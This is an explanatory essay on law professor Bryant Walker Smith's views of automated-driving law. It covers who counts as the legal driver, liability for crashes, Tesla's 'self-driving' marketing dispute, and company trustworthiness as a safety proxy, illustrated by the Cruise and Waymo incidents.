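# Bryant Walker Smith on automated driving law and AI liability

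## Why Smith says automated driving is legal and the company is the driver

Bryant Walker Smith is a law professor at the University of South Carolina who also trained as a civil engineer. He has written about the law of automated driving since 2012. According to his biography at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, he coauthored the levels of driving automation that engineers and regulators use around the world and drafted a model state law on automated driving. In February 2026 he testified about automated driving before the US Senate Commerce Committee.

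Smith holds that the company that deploys an automated vehicle is its driver. He also thinks that existing liability law can probably handle such vehicles, that a company's trustworthiness is the best advance sign of its product's safety, and that Congress should let states and cities keep their power over what drives on their roads. These views rest on his earlier claim that automated driving was probably legal in the United States before any legislature permitted it.

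### Levels of automation and kinds of liability

The levels come from J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE International. They run from 0 to 5 and depend on how much of the driving is left to a human. At level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must keep watching the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is an example. At level 4, the system performs the whole driving task within set limits, such as one city, and needs no human to take over. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver on board, operate at level 4. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance systems, and levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on Smith's website, gives a test for telling the two groups apart: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

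A level describes what the automaker commits to, regardless of how the car performs on the road. Smith called the levels "a promise by the automaker to the user" in an interview in Stanford CIS's *The Way We Talk About Autonomy Is a Lie, and That's Dangerous*. So an automated driving system that crashes is still an automated driving system, and a driver assistance system is still driver assistance even if it goes a hundred miles without a correction.

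Two branches of injury law also matter here. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver looks at a phone and hits a cyclist. Product liability is a maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defect in a product, as when a new car's brakes fail. When a human drives, the two are fairly easy to tell apart, because the driver is responsible for the driving and the manufacturer for the car. An automated driving system is a product that drives, so a single mistake can look like either negligence or a product defect.

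### What "probably legal" means

Smith's *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2014), a law review article of about 110 pages, followed a white paper he published in 2012. Many people assumed at the time that driverless cars were illegal. Wikipedia described them as illegal on most public roads, and a New York Times op-ed described them as illegal in all fifty states. Smith's premise is that people may do whatever the law does not prohibit, so an inventor needs no statute authorizing the invention. He therefore searched an international treaty, the rules of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the federal regulator of vehicle safety) and the vehicle codes of all fifty states for any rule that forbids a computer to steer, brake and accelerate without real-time human input.

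The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic complicated Smith's argument because it requires every vehicle to have a driver who is "at all times … able to control" it. The convention has the force of a federal statute, so no state can waive it. Smith offered two replies in a blog post also titled *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*. First, humans could control the research vehicles of the day, since they could start them, stop them and intervene along the way. Second, even a vehicle with nobody behind the wheel would probably comply if it performed at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human driver would, because such a vehicle is in effect under control. Today's robotaxis depend on the second reply, which is more contestable because it replaces a requirement about what a driver is able to do with one about how the vehicle behaves. Smith expected the technology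 to influence how the treaty is read far more than the treaty would influence the technology.

Federal vehicle rules posed less of an obstacle. NHTSA sets federal motor vehicle safety standards for things like brakes and lights, but it does not approve designs, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. No such standard for automated driving systems existed when Smith wrote, so an ordinary car did not break a federal rule merely because a computer drove it. Smith's conclusion covers the activity of automated driving but not every vehicle that might be built for it, and a car without the ordinary controls may not meet the existing standards. Bode (2026), writing for Techdirt, described an NHTSA investigation into whether Tesla's Cybercab, designed without a steering wheel or pedals, meets them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had requested and received an exemption from NHTSA.

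Smith found no general ban in the state codes either, but he found many rules that assume a human driver. New York required drivers to keep one hand on the steering wheel, but did not require them to steer with it. The District of Columbia required a driver's "full time and attention". Codes also told drivers to act in "reasonable" or "prudent" ways, and it was unclear how those words applied to a decision that an engineer made long before the trip.

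Nevada, Florida and California had by then passed laws on automated vehicles. Smith read these laws as mostly adding restrictions, although newspapers reported that they had legalized the vehicles. Nevada, for example, required special registration of the vehicle and its operator. Neighboring Arizona had no such requirement because a similar bill had failed there.

Smith's "probably" is a significant qualification. "It comes down to a question of interpretation or enforcement discretion," he said in an interview reproduced in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?* He expected a state that welcomes the technology to conclude that its laws already allow it, and a resistant state to conclude the opposite from similar wording. "Legal" here therefore means roughly that automated driving is not clearly illegal and is workable where officials are friendly. Smith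 accordingly advised supporters to audit the existing code closely before writing a new one, and to change only what stands in the way.

Smith's reading of the treaty has held up well in practice, since Waymo operates in both California and Texas and neither state could have excused it from a federal treaty. Later events are weaker evidence for his reading of the state codes, because so many states stopped relying on interpretation and wrote new law. Transportation Policy Research Center's *AV Policy Overview ULC Act* (2023), drawing on figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted 18 states that did not require an operator in the vehicle for at least some levels of automation, eight that did, and five that did not address the point. The eight are consistent with Smith's premise, which always allowed for prohibitions. But in most of the country the answer now depends on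 the statute, and his default rule matters mainly where there isn't one.

### Who gets the ticket

In his treaty argument, Smith did not choose whether a vehicle's legal driver was a human, a computer or a company. He wrote that the vehicle could be under control in any of these cases. He had raised this problem in December 2012 in a short piece for New Scientist, which Slate reran under the headline "How Do You Ticket a Driverless Car?"

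An answer came in 2019. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers who draft model legislation, approved the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), with Smith as its reporter, the expert who drafts for the committee. The mechanism runs through vehicle registration:

1. A company declares to the state that it is an "automated-driving provider". It represents, under penalty of perjury, that it can do the job and that sufficient evidence shows its system can follow the rules of the road.
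2. The provider designates particular vehicles as its own responsibility.
3. The owner of an automated vehicle can register it only if a provider has designated it.
4. Whenever the automated driving system is performing the driving task, the provider is the vehicle's exclusive legal driver.

A carmaker that sells automated cars to families would thus be the driver of cars it does not own. A startup that converts ordinary cars and runs its own ride service would be both owner and driver. No company has to volunteer as the driver, but customers are unlikely to buy a car they cannot register, and the drafters counted on that pressure.

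The drafters chose companies because an automated vehicle stays safe only if some technically competent organization keeps supplying data, software updates and support, and an individual owner may have no technical knowledge. They wrote in their comments that such vehicles will be driven "not by individuals or even computers but by companies". The provider must take reasonable steps to comply with traffic law, and it is also responsible for any violation. A company therefore does not break the law just by building a car that can cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. If the car speeds, the company gets the ticket. Who pays for injuries is a separate matter, and the Act leaves other legal remedies in place.

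A uniform act binds nobody until a state enacts it. Washington State legislators considered a bill based on this one, summarized in the state House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis*. A bill before the Maine Legislature had a similar rule, under which the "provider" is the operator whenever the system is engaged. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, called the model law a major improvement on an earlier effort in *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, but advised states to wait. A provider must have helped develop an automated driving system, have filed a safety self-assessment with NHTSA, or be registered there as a manufacturer, and the institute thought these conditions needlessly limit who can own and manage a fleet.

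Smith (2026) put the idea more broadly in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, his written replies to senators after the hearing. He stated that automated vehicles "are operated by the companies that develop and deploy them". The companies act through machine agents (the hardware and software of the automated driving system) and human agents, including the remote assistants who communicate with vehicles, passengers and emergency crews. Under the 2019 Act a company becomes the driver by filing a declaration, whereas the 2026 version treats it as the driver because of what it does, even if it files nothing.

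Including human workers as the company's agents fills a gap in the 2019 Act, which did not cover remote driving. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who has written with Smith on robotaxis, describes these workers in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026). Most remote helpers give the vehicle information and advice, but some can brake, accelerate and steer in real time. Connections lag or drop, workers tire or misread the scene, and a surge of requests can overwhelm the staff. Waymo faced something like that surge in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power outage knocked out traffic signals, its cars sent requests for help at dark intersections, and its staff could not keep up. It would be hard to blame the resulting gridlock on the software alone or on any one worker, and treating both as agents of a single driver makes that unnecessary.

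The broader version, "the companies that develop and deploy," does not specify which company is meant when one firm develops the system, a second owns the fleet and a third employs the remote staff. The 2019 declaration required one of them to name itself. A legislature that adopted Smith's view would probably still need something like that declaration.

The law could treat someone or something other than the company as the driver, and in some places it already does. For its ride-hailing rules, Utah Legislature's *HB0101* (2019) counts the automated driving system as a "transportation network driver" when it is dispatched in driverless operation. Owners are a familiar choice, since many cities already mail speed-camera tickets to a car's registered owner. Choosing the person who switches the system on would be closest to present habits. The Uniform Act's drafters warned that in a state with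 no special rule, the old, broad definitions of "driver" might apply to the occupant, the owner and the manufacturer all at once.

| Legal driver | Who gets the ticket if a robotaxi speeds | Who gets it if a privately owned automated car speeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company (Smith) | The robotaxi company | The company that vouched for the car |
| The software | Nobody able to pay, unless the law names someone behind it | The same |
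| The owner | Whoever holds title to the fleet, perhaps a leasing firm | The buyer, who cannot change how the car drives |
| The person who switched it on | The passenger who pressed "start", or nobody if the car was empty | The person in the seat, who may have been asleep |

For robotaxis, Smith's answer is the best of these because the company is the only party that can correct the behavior. Private cars are harder. The Law Commission of England and Wales tentatively proposed a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who would keep duties such as roadworthiness, conduct after a crash and children's seat belts, which a distant company cannot fasten. The American drafters called this approach thoughtful but declined it because it would blur a clean split between human and automated driving. Their own split is not perfectly clean either, because their text requires that an automated vehicle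 be properly maintained but deliberately leaves open who must maintain it.

A state also needs a way to punish the company it names as the driver. It cannot take away a driving license, as it does with a human who keeps speeding, because a provider under the Act does not hold one. It can withdraw its recognition of the provider or the registration of the provider's vehicles, but either would be a drastic response to repeated illegal turns. The drafters suggested that states might build a system for tracking and sanctioning providers like the one for human drivers. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* that as of September 2026 police and state officials were still working out how to punish the companies, even as the cars collected more tickets. In one incident in Austin, as many as five Waymo vehicles blocked police and emergency crews responding to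 a shooting.

### Tesla and the word "self-driving"

When a Tesla owner uses Full Self-Driving, the owner, not Tesla, is legally the driver and gets the ticket, because the system is driver assistance and the human must watch the road. Smith cares about the name because a buyer who takes "self-driving" literally will wrongly think that someone or something else is responsible for the driving.

Smith had objected to Tesla's name "full self-driving" for years. In Stanford CIS's *Tesla 'full self-driving' vehicles can't drive themselves*, he said the name went from misleading and irresponsible to "something that could be called fraudulent". In Stanford CIS's *Tesla has a huge incentive to deploy self-driving tech*, he said that to him "full" meant falling asleep in downtown Manhattan and letting the car drive to the mountains of Maine in winter.

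Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, sets aside the word "full" and makes a narrower case that is easier to defend. He documents how developers and regulators use the term "self-driving" and finds a broad consensus that it correctly refers only to a system whose user does not need to pay attention. The most damaging evidence is Tesla's own usage, which makes it hard for the company to argue that the word has always meant something looser. PAVE, a coalition that educates the public about automated vehicles, has also stated that systems requiring human oversight "are not self-driving and should not be called self-driving".

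Waymo announced in *Why you'll hear us say autonomous driving* (2021) that it would stop using the term "self-driving", and one of its partners praised the "distinction" between "self-driving" and "autonomous". If the terms differ, at least some people in the industry already understood "self-driving" as the weaker one, despite the settled meaning Smith found among professionals. Social researchers writing in Technology and Society cite survey evidence that consumers are confused about whether they can already buy a self-driving car, and they partly blame the SAE levels that Smith helped to write. That confusion supports a claim that the name misleads, and it suggests that the professionals' meaning never reached many car buyers.

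Tesla's defense has shifted over time. When the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused it of false advertising in 2023, the company replied that the agency had known about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). It also invoked the First Amendment. At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers pointed to the many disclosures telling drivers to supervise, and said "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024).

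The disclosures are Tesla's best argument, because a customer who reads them learns the truth. The point about future updates is riskier. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, Smith (2021) had argued that California's testing rules cover unfinished automated driving systems that still use human drivers for safety, and that Tesla was ignoring those rules. The more firmly Tesla says that updates will make its product automated, the more the product sounds like the unfinished system Smith said Tesla was testing without permission.

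The DMV won its case after an administrative law judge heard it over five days in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licenses for 30 days each. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The agency adopted the findings on December 16, 2025, and announced them in California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It concluded that both names were misleading, as was a line on Tesla's website promising trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It softened the penalty by permanently staying the manufacturer suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot". Smith's Stanford biography lists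 work as an expert witness for the State of California but does not name the case, so it does not establish that he testified in this one.

Tesla complied, and the California DMV closed the matter in February 2026 without a suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). The company had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the agency accepted the new name. Under the stricter definition in Smith's article, "self-driving" means that the user need not pay attention, so "self-driving (supervised)" contradicts itself.

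Tesla did not accept the finding. After the December decision, it said that "not one single customer came forward" to complain, according to KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing*. In a complaint dated February 13, 2026, it asked a California court to overturn the ruling, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Tesla has been more willing to drop the term "Self-Driving" abroad. It renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China in May, according to Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD Tesla Assisted Driving in China* (2026), and dropped the "Self-Driving" branding in Europe in October to satisfy regulators there.

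Customers suing over the same marketing have had a harder time than the DMV. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of California buyers sue as a class over Tesla's claim that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The judges held that the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the claim, a problem that evidence about the meaning of "self-driving" could not have fixed. They did not decide whether the claim was false.

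## Who pays when an automated vehicle crashes

If a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, Smith would send the ticket to the company. The pedestrian still needs money for hospital bills and lost wages, which she will mostly seek from insurers or through a lawsuit under state law. Smith thinks this system, despite its faults, can probably cope with automated driving.

### What a company owes after the sale

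For most of the twentieth century, manufacturers lost track of their products once they sold them. Smith (2013) argued in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, published in the Georgetown Law Journal the next year, that connected products change this. He uses "proximity" to mean a seller's information about, access to and control over its products, their users and their uses. He argued that as proximity grows, sellers may owe more to the people their products endanger, including strangers who never bought anything.

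He starts from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential 1998 summary of American law. Under the Restatement, a seller must warn people about a danger after the sale only if four conditions hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
- It can reach them with a warning they can act on.
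- The risk is great enough to justify the trouble.

The Restatement's drafters thought such warnings were "invariably costly". That is a hard argument for a company that already sends messages to its cars.

Suppose an automaker's fleet data show that its automated cars brake late when low sun reflects off wet pavement. Engineers write a fix, but the company still hasn't released it two months later, when one of the cars hits a cyclist. On Smith's analysis, the cyclist's best claim depends partly on when the company sold that car. If it sold the car after seeing the data, she can argue that it knowingly sold a dangerous design. If it sold the car earlier, she can argue that it should have warned the owner through the dashboard. In either case, she can argue that it should have sent the fix, since it could install it remotely.

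The claim about the update is the most ambitious, because courts have repeatedly refused to make manufacturers retrofit products they have already sold. The three leading exceptions come from aviation, where aircraft makers kept advising customers on maintenance and overhaul. Smith thinks a company with continuing control over its cars is more like those aircraft makers than like an ordinary seller. He also suggests that an update may work like a new sale, so that a court would judge the company by what it knew at the time of the update.

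Courts have good reasons to hesitate before imposing a duty to update. Such a duty could discourage companies from building updatable products, as Smith concedes, and a rushed update could introduce a new hazard. He also warns that a court may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a company may not escape the duty by collecting less data. Smith was forecasting where the law might go. Lawyers now raise the issue with industry. Mondaq's *Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, advises manufacturers and operators to examine whether and when software updates are necessary.

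### A bigger slice of a smaller pie

Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, expects automated vehicles to crash less often and less severely than human drivers, which should lower the total cost of crashes. Driver error plays a role in some 94% of crashes today, while one older study found that vehicle problems were the sole cause of only 2% and a partial cause of another 10%. Once a computer makes the driving decisions, many of the remaining crashes will raise questions about its design, so the industry will bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie".

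Whether the industry's total bill rises or falls depends on its share of crash costs and on how large those costs are, and Smith says the outcome is unclear. NHTSA put the cost of American crashes in 2010 at $836 billion. In an example with invented percentages, automated driving halves that cost and the industry's share rises from 2% to 20%. Society would save $418 billion, but the industry's bill would rise from about $17 billion to about $84 billion. With crash costs halved, the industry's bill would stay the same only if its share rose to 4%.

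The $836 billion figure is uncertain. Other established values for a human life give totals from about $500 billion to more than $1 trillion. Smith tells readers to treat his results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The industry's share of liability could also grow beyond its actual contribution to crashes. Smith imagines a careless human driver who runs a stop sign and hits an automated car. If a human had been driving the second car, she would probably owe nothing, because she had the right of way. But a jury might expect an automated driving system to notice that the other car was not slowing down and to get out of the way. The injured passengers have a strong incentive to make that argument if the careless driver has no money. Even if the jury puts most of the fault on that driver, the passengers might collect some or all of their damages from the manufacturer.

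However, nobody could collect the whole $836 billion in court. About a third of it is economic cost, such as medical care, property damage, lost work and congestion. The rest is the value NHTSA put on lost life and diminished quality of life, about $9 million per death, based on evidence of what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. A person who dies cannot collect for the years she lost, and her family's claim usually covers only part of that value. A driver who carelessly hits a tree and the commuters stuck behind the wreck have nobody to sue.

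Even a victim with a strong claim may find that the other driver cannot pay. When Smith wrote, most states required only $25,000 of insurance coverage per death, less than 0.3% of NHTSA's estimate of what a death costs. About one motorist in eight had no insurance in 2012, and median household net worth was $69,000 in 2011. A large company can pay far more. Part of the industry's larger share of crash liability would therefore be money that victims now go without. Smith counts compensation, like safety, as a goal of liability law.

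### Exposure, uncertainty and selling rides

Smith distinguishes a company's "liability exposure", the amount it will actually pay, from its "liability uncertainty", its lack of confidence about that amount. A company that confidently expects to pay $1,000 per car can add $1,000 to the price. One that expects to pay anywhere from $500 to $10,000 may delay its launch or charge for something near the worst case. Both could slow the adoption of a safer technology, but they call for different remedies. A legal cap on damages reduces exposure by leaving more of the cost with victims, while better crash data can reduce uncertainty without reducing victims' compensation.

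To see how liability might affect prices, Smith assumed that every vehicle was automated (he calls this "pure fantasy") and that the industry paid 54% of all societal crash costs, a share he describes as essentially arbitrary. He then updated total crash costs to $975 billion. If automation halved those costs, a manufacturer that covered each year's liability from that year's sales would have to add about $15,000 to the price of every car. A company selling rides would have to add about eight cents per mile, or about four cents after subtracting what motorists already pay for liability insurance.

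Eight cents a mile is a meaningful amount, but Americans have absorbed changes of that size before. Adjusted for inflation, fuel cost between eight and eighteen cents per mile from 1990 to 2015, and the changes seem to have had little effect on how far people drove. Smith notes that this comparison is weak because a commuter who has to get to work can do so without an automated taxi.

Selling rides also helps a company deal with uncertainty, because it can change its fares as it learns how often its vehicles crash. The company also keeps control of its old vehicles and can retire them before claims over them become a burden. Smith's earlier article describes that burden on makers of small aircraft, who had sold tens of thousands of planes between the 1940s and the 1970s. By the mid-1980s they were selling fewer than a thousand a year, and the price of each new plane had to help cover claims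 over the old ones.

The history of driver assistance supports Smith's doubt that liability will stop the technology. A 1993 report for the Federal Highway Administration predicted that fear of lawsuits would probably deter companies from working on advanced vehicle controls unless the federal government limited their liability. Automakers later sold many such systems without special exemptions. Volvo, Google and Daimler have said publicly that they would accept liability for their automated systems, at least when the technology was at fault. These statements commit the companies to less than they seem to, because the companies can still dispute fault, causation and damages.

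### Does proving a defect cost too much?

Smith concluded in 2017 that current product liability law was "probably compatible" with the *adoption* of automated driving. That could be true even if the law served many victims badly, and the serious disagreement is about how well it serves them.

Take someone with a broken wrist and $20,000 in losses. If a human driver ran a red light and hit her, she can show negligence by describing what the driver did. If she claims that an automated driving system had a defective design, she generally has to show that the design was unreasonable, often by identifying a better one. That may require expert witnesses who cost more than her claim is worth. Smith acknowledges that this expense deters both injured people and their lawyers. A decade of verdicts that he drew from the legal database Westlaw fits that account:

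| Type of motor vehicle claim | Cases in the data | Verdicts for the defendant | Median award when the plaintiff won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence, all injuries | 81,842 | 35% | $30,000 |
| Product liability, all injuries | 4,706 | 53% | $2,000,000 |
| Negligence, deaths only | 2,670 | 38% | $2,000,000 |
| Product liability, deaths only | 230 | 64% | $5,000,000 |

The median product liability award is more than sixty times the median negligence award across all injuries, but only two and a half times as large for deaths. This is most likely because few people bring product liability claims over minor injuries. Smith expects that if these patterns hold, a shift to product liability will leave plaintiffs suing mainly over serious injuries, winning less often, and collecting somewhat more when they win. His price estimates do not address this problem, because he assumes that recovering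 money costs no more through product liability than through negligence.

In 2019, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed "manufacturer enterprise responsibility", under which makers of highly automated vehicles would pay for bodily injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, whether or not anyone could prove a defect. In exchange, injured people would give up ordinary lawsuits against the makers, a bargain similar to workers' compensation. The woman with the broken wrist would be paid, but so would people whose injuries no reasonable design could have prevented. The scheme would begin only once these vehicles made up a quarter of those registered, or about 65 million of the 260 million that Smith counted, so it would not help people whom robotaxis injure today.

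William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, would keep fault but make it easier to prove. They propose that the law recognize a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver, and hold the manufacturer responsible when it breaches that duty. The woman with the broken wrist would then need to show that the light was red, without anyone having to inspect the software. A human standard may be too lenient for a machine that can see in every direction at once, but product liability could still cover cases where a better machine would have avoided the crash.

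This proposal is close to Smith's position. Smith expects plaintiffs to argue that a system performed unreasonably if either a human driver or a comparable automated system could have done better. Widen and Koopman in effect use the comparison with a human driver and add a cheaper method of proof. Their proposal also fits Smith's later view that the company is the driver, because a company that drives can drive negligently.

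Smith offers answers within current law. Some legal doctrines let a jury infer a defect or negligence from the crash, without detailed evidence of what went wrong inside the machine. Companies may also pay clear claims quickly to avoid litigation, and most crash claims today never reach a lawsuit. An insurer that has paid a victim can pursue the manufacturer in her place, and an insurer with thousands of small claims can afford experts that she cannot. But these answers depend on generous courts and cooperative companies. For ordinary crashes, Widen and Koopman's rule looks like the safer choice, since it would help a victim even if the company is determined to fight her claim.

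### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In 2019, a Tesla driver in Florida who was relying on the car's driver assistance system ran a stop sign and hit two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In his 2026 answers to senators, Smith said Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash. An independent computer expert then recovered the data from a module in the vehicle, and Tesla acknowledged only afterward that it also had this "collision snapshot" on its own servers.

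In August 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury assigned about a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge upheld the award, concluding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

The case is an indirect test of Smith's view because it concerned driver assistance. A human was legally driving and bore most of the blame, whereas a robotaxi has no human driver to share it. Still, the outcome resembles what Smith described in 2017: adding a safety or driver assistance system can make a manufacturer potentially liable for a crash that would once have been only the human drivers' problem. The outcome also shows that a jury applying existing law can hold a technology company liable for a death.

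The case is much less reassuring about ordinary crashes. The plaintiffs needed six years and an outside expert to get this far, and few lawyers would take that on for a broken wrist. Smith had predicted that data would be essential to these claims and could be expensive to collect and interpret. In this case the company also denied having the data. The size of the award adds to liability uncertainty because more than four-fifths of it was punitive damages, which makes it little help to an insurer estimating the cost of the next crash.

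### Forced arbitration

Smith told the senators that the victims could sue Tesla only because they were not its customers. Customers may have agreed to forced arbitration, a contract term that sends their claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. If a robotaxi company's terms of service include such a clause, a pedestrian hurt in a crash could take the case to a jury, while a passenger hurt in the same crash could have to go to arbitration.

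Smith objects largely because public trials also benefit people who aren't involved in them. Few cases reach a verdict, but Smith points out that those verdicts give other parties a benchmark for settling, and that appeals clarify the law. Smith told the senators that juries also push manufacturers to keep up with new technology when federal standards fall behind. The public might never have learned about Tesla's missing data if the case had gone to private arbitration.

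The case for arbitration is strongest for small claims, where product liability is weakest. An arbitrator can usually hear a claim faster and less formally than a court, which could help someone with $20,000 in losses. Companies get more predictable costs and may pass some of the savings on to customers. But a company could offer arbitration *after* a crash and let the injured person choose. Cheaper procedures also tend to limit a claimant's access to company records, which would do the most harm in a case like *Benavides*. Banning forced arbitration would not end secrecy, though, because parties can also settle privately. The robotaxi company Cruise settled with a pedestrian whom one of its vehicles dragged in 2023, and the terms never became public.

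Arbitration becomes more important if companies sell rides, as Smith prefers. He noted in 2013 that subscriptions and online terms would create new contracts between customers and companies they had never dealt with directly. A robotaxi passenger typically has to accept the company's terms before booking a ride, whereas a passenger in a friend's car has usually signed nothing with its manufacturer. As robotaxis replace private cars, more of the people hurt in crashes could already have agreed to arbitrate instead of going to court.

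## Judging safety by the company, and what carries over to other AI

Lawsuits decide who pays after a crash, but an official deciding whether to allow a new robotaxi service needs a way to judge its safety beforehand. Smith (2026) told senators in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* that the "best proxy" for the safety of automated vehicles is the trustworthiness of the companies that develop and deploy them. If the company is the driver, as he argues, the car's safety depends on the company.

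### Why Smith wants a proxy

Investigators can evaluate an automated vehicle's performance after a crash if they have credible data. Smith argues that predicting its safety is much harder. Smith wrote to the senators afterward that establishing safety directly takes "literally millions of miles" of real driving. Establishing safety with respect to deaths takes hundreds of millions.

Deaths are rare per mile, even on American roads. In 2013 the national rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives *n* miles without a death. If its true death rate were *r* per mile, its chance of getting that far without one would be e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So to be 95% confident that the fleet's death rate is below the 2013 average, a company needs this many miles with no deaths at all:

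3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A startup with 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need 55 years to drive the required distance. A single death in that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful for a company that keeps changing its software and moving into new cities.

### The test

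*The Trustworthy Company*, an outline on Smith's website, lists what such a company does. *The Trustworthy Company* has three elements, each with three parts:

1. The company shares its safety philosophy. It explains what it is doing, why it thinks this is reasonably safe, and why the public can believe the explanation.
2. It makes the public a promise. It will market only what it reasonably believes is safe, be candid about its limitations and failures, and make things right when it fails.
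3. It keeps the promise. It manages public expectations appropriately, supervises the product through its entire life, and mitigates harm promptly, fully and publicly.

In 2019, Smith was already citing the law review article of the same name as forthcoming. In late November 2026, he still listed it in *Publications*, his online list of his work, as forthcoming in the Georgetown Law Journal.

A company can win trust through good advertising without being trustworthy. Stanford CIS's *What the autonomous vehicles industry should learn from the Boeing 737 Max* reports Smith's suggestion that people ask whether they trust the companies and regulators behind automated vehicles, rather than whether the public trusts the vehicles.

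The promise in Smith's test is also broader than the one companies usually have in mind. After a Tesla driver died using the company's driver assistance system in 2018, Tesla denied responsibility. It said that liability requires "a broken promise, and there was none here", and that the driver knew he had to pay attention. In *Tesla's Fatal Crash*, Smith (2018) asked the company for more "introspection, credibility, and nuance". Under his test, Tesla makes its promise to the public, including people who never bought a Tesla or read its warnings.

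### Cruise in 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise described the crash to NHTSA the next morning without mentioning the dragging. Its employees tried to play a video of it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing. The written report Cruise filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the company gave NHTSA a copy of the video that day. A later report, ten days after the crash, did not correct the omission. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California gave this account in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024), which also announced that Cruise would pay a $500,000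 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. NHTSA had separately fined the company $1.5 million, according to the radio station KSFO.

In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) was angriest about what Cruise told the public. The company gave reporters an account of the crash that left out the dragging, then decided not to update it. Its vice president for communications said at the time that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Cruise later released its law firm's report on the affair but blacked out much of the technical analysis, including the number of exterior views the car's cameras could capture. Smith also objected to the shorthand "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", because it left out the human driver who hit her first and fled.

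Cruise clearly failed the parts of the test about candor and mitigating harm publicly. But the case is weaker evidence than it seems that the test predicts safety. The dishonesty Smith describes came after the crash, so no one could have used it to foresee the crash. An honest company could also have built a car that failed to detect a person underneath it.

Smith told the senators that a trustworthy company learns broadly from a failure, because one unforeseen risk points to many foreseeable ones. He had assumed that after the Cruise crash every developer would make its vehicles able to sense what was under them, but Waymo vehicles then killed a cat and a dog in circumstances that suggested to him that he was wrong.

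### Waymo and the San Francisco power outage

Waymo's gridlock during the December 2025 outage is a harder case for the test. The Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee, which advised the US Department of Transportation, had warned of almost this situation a year earlier. It said automated vehicles might fail to get through intersections with dead signals, and might stop in hazardous places when a power outage or heavy cellular demand slowed contact with human advisors. Smith was the committee's vice chair, so he was partly judging Waymo by whether it had followed his own panel's advice.

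Smith responded within days in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and said he was speculating. He suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection, that they might have received advice from the remote assistants and rejected it, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests for help. Some robotaxis were blocking others, which suggested to him that treating each car as independent could make a jam harder to clear.

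He also questioned whether vehicles that need this help belong at level 4. If a car waiting for advice just pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

Smith asked Waymo to explain what had happened, what it still didn't know, and when it would fix the problem. On December 23, Waymo wrote that its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. It said the cars sometimes ask a human to confirm the choice, and that a backlog of these requests had built up.

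Smith credited the company for this explanation and for describing its next steps, but he objected to phrases such as "an event of this magnitude". The outage affected part of one city, where only a couple of thousand automated vehicles were operating. A large earthquake or a regional loss of cell service would be far worse, and might come when many more people depend on robotaxis.

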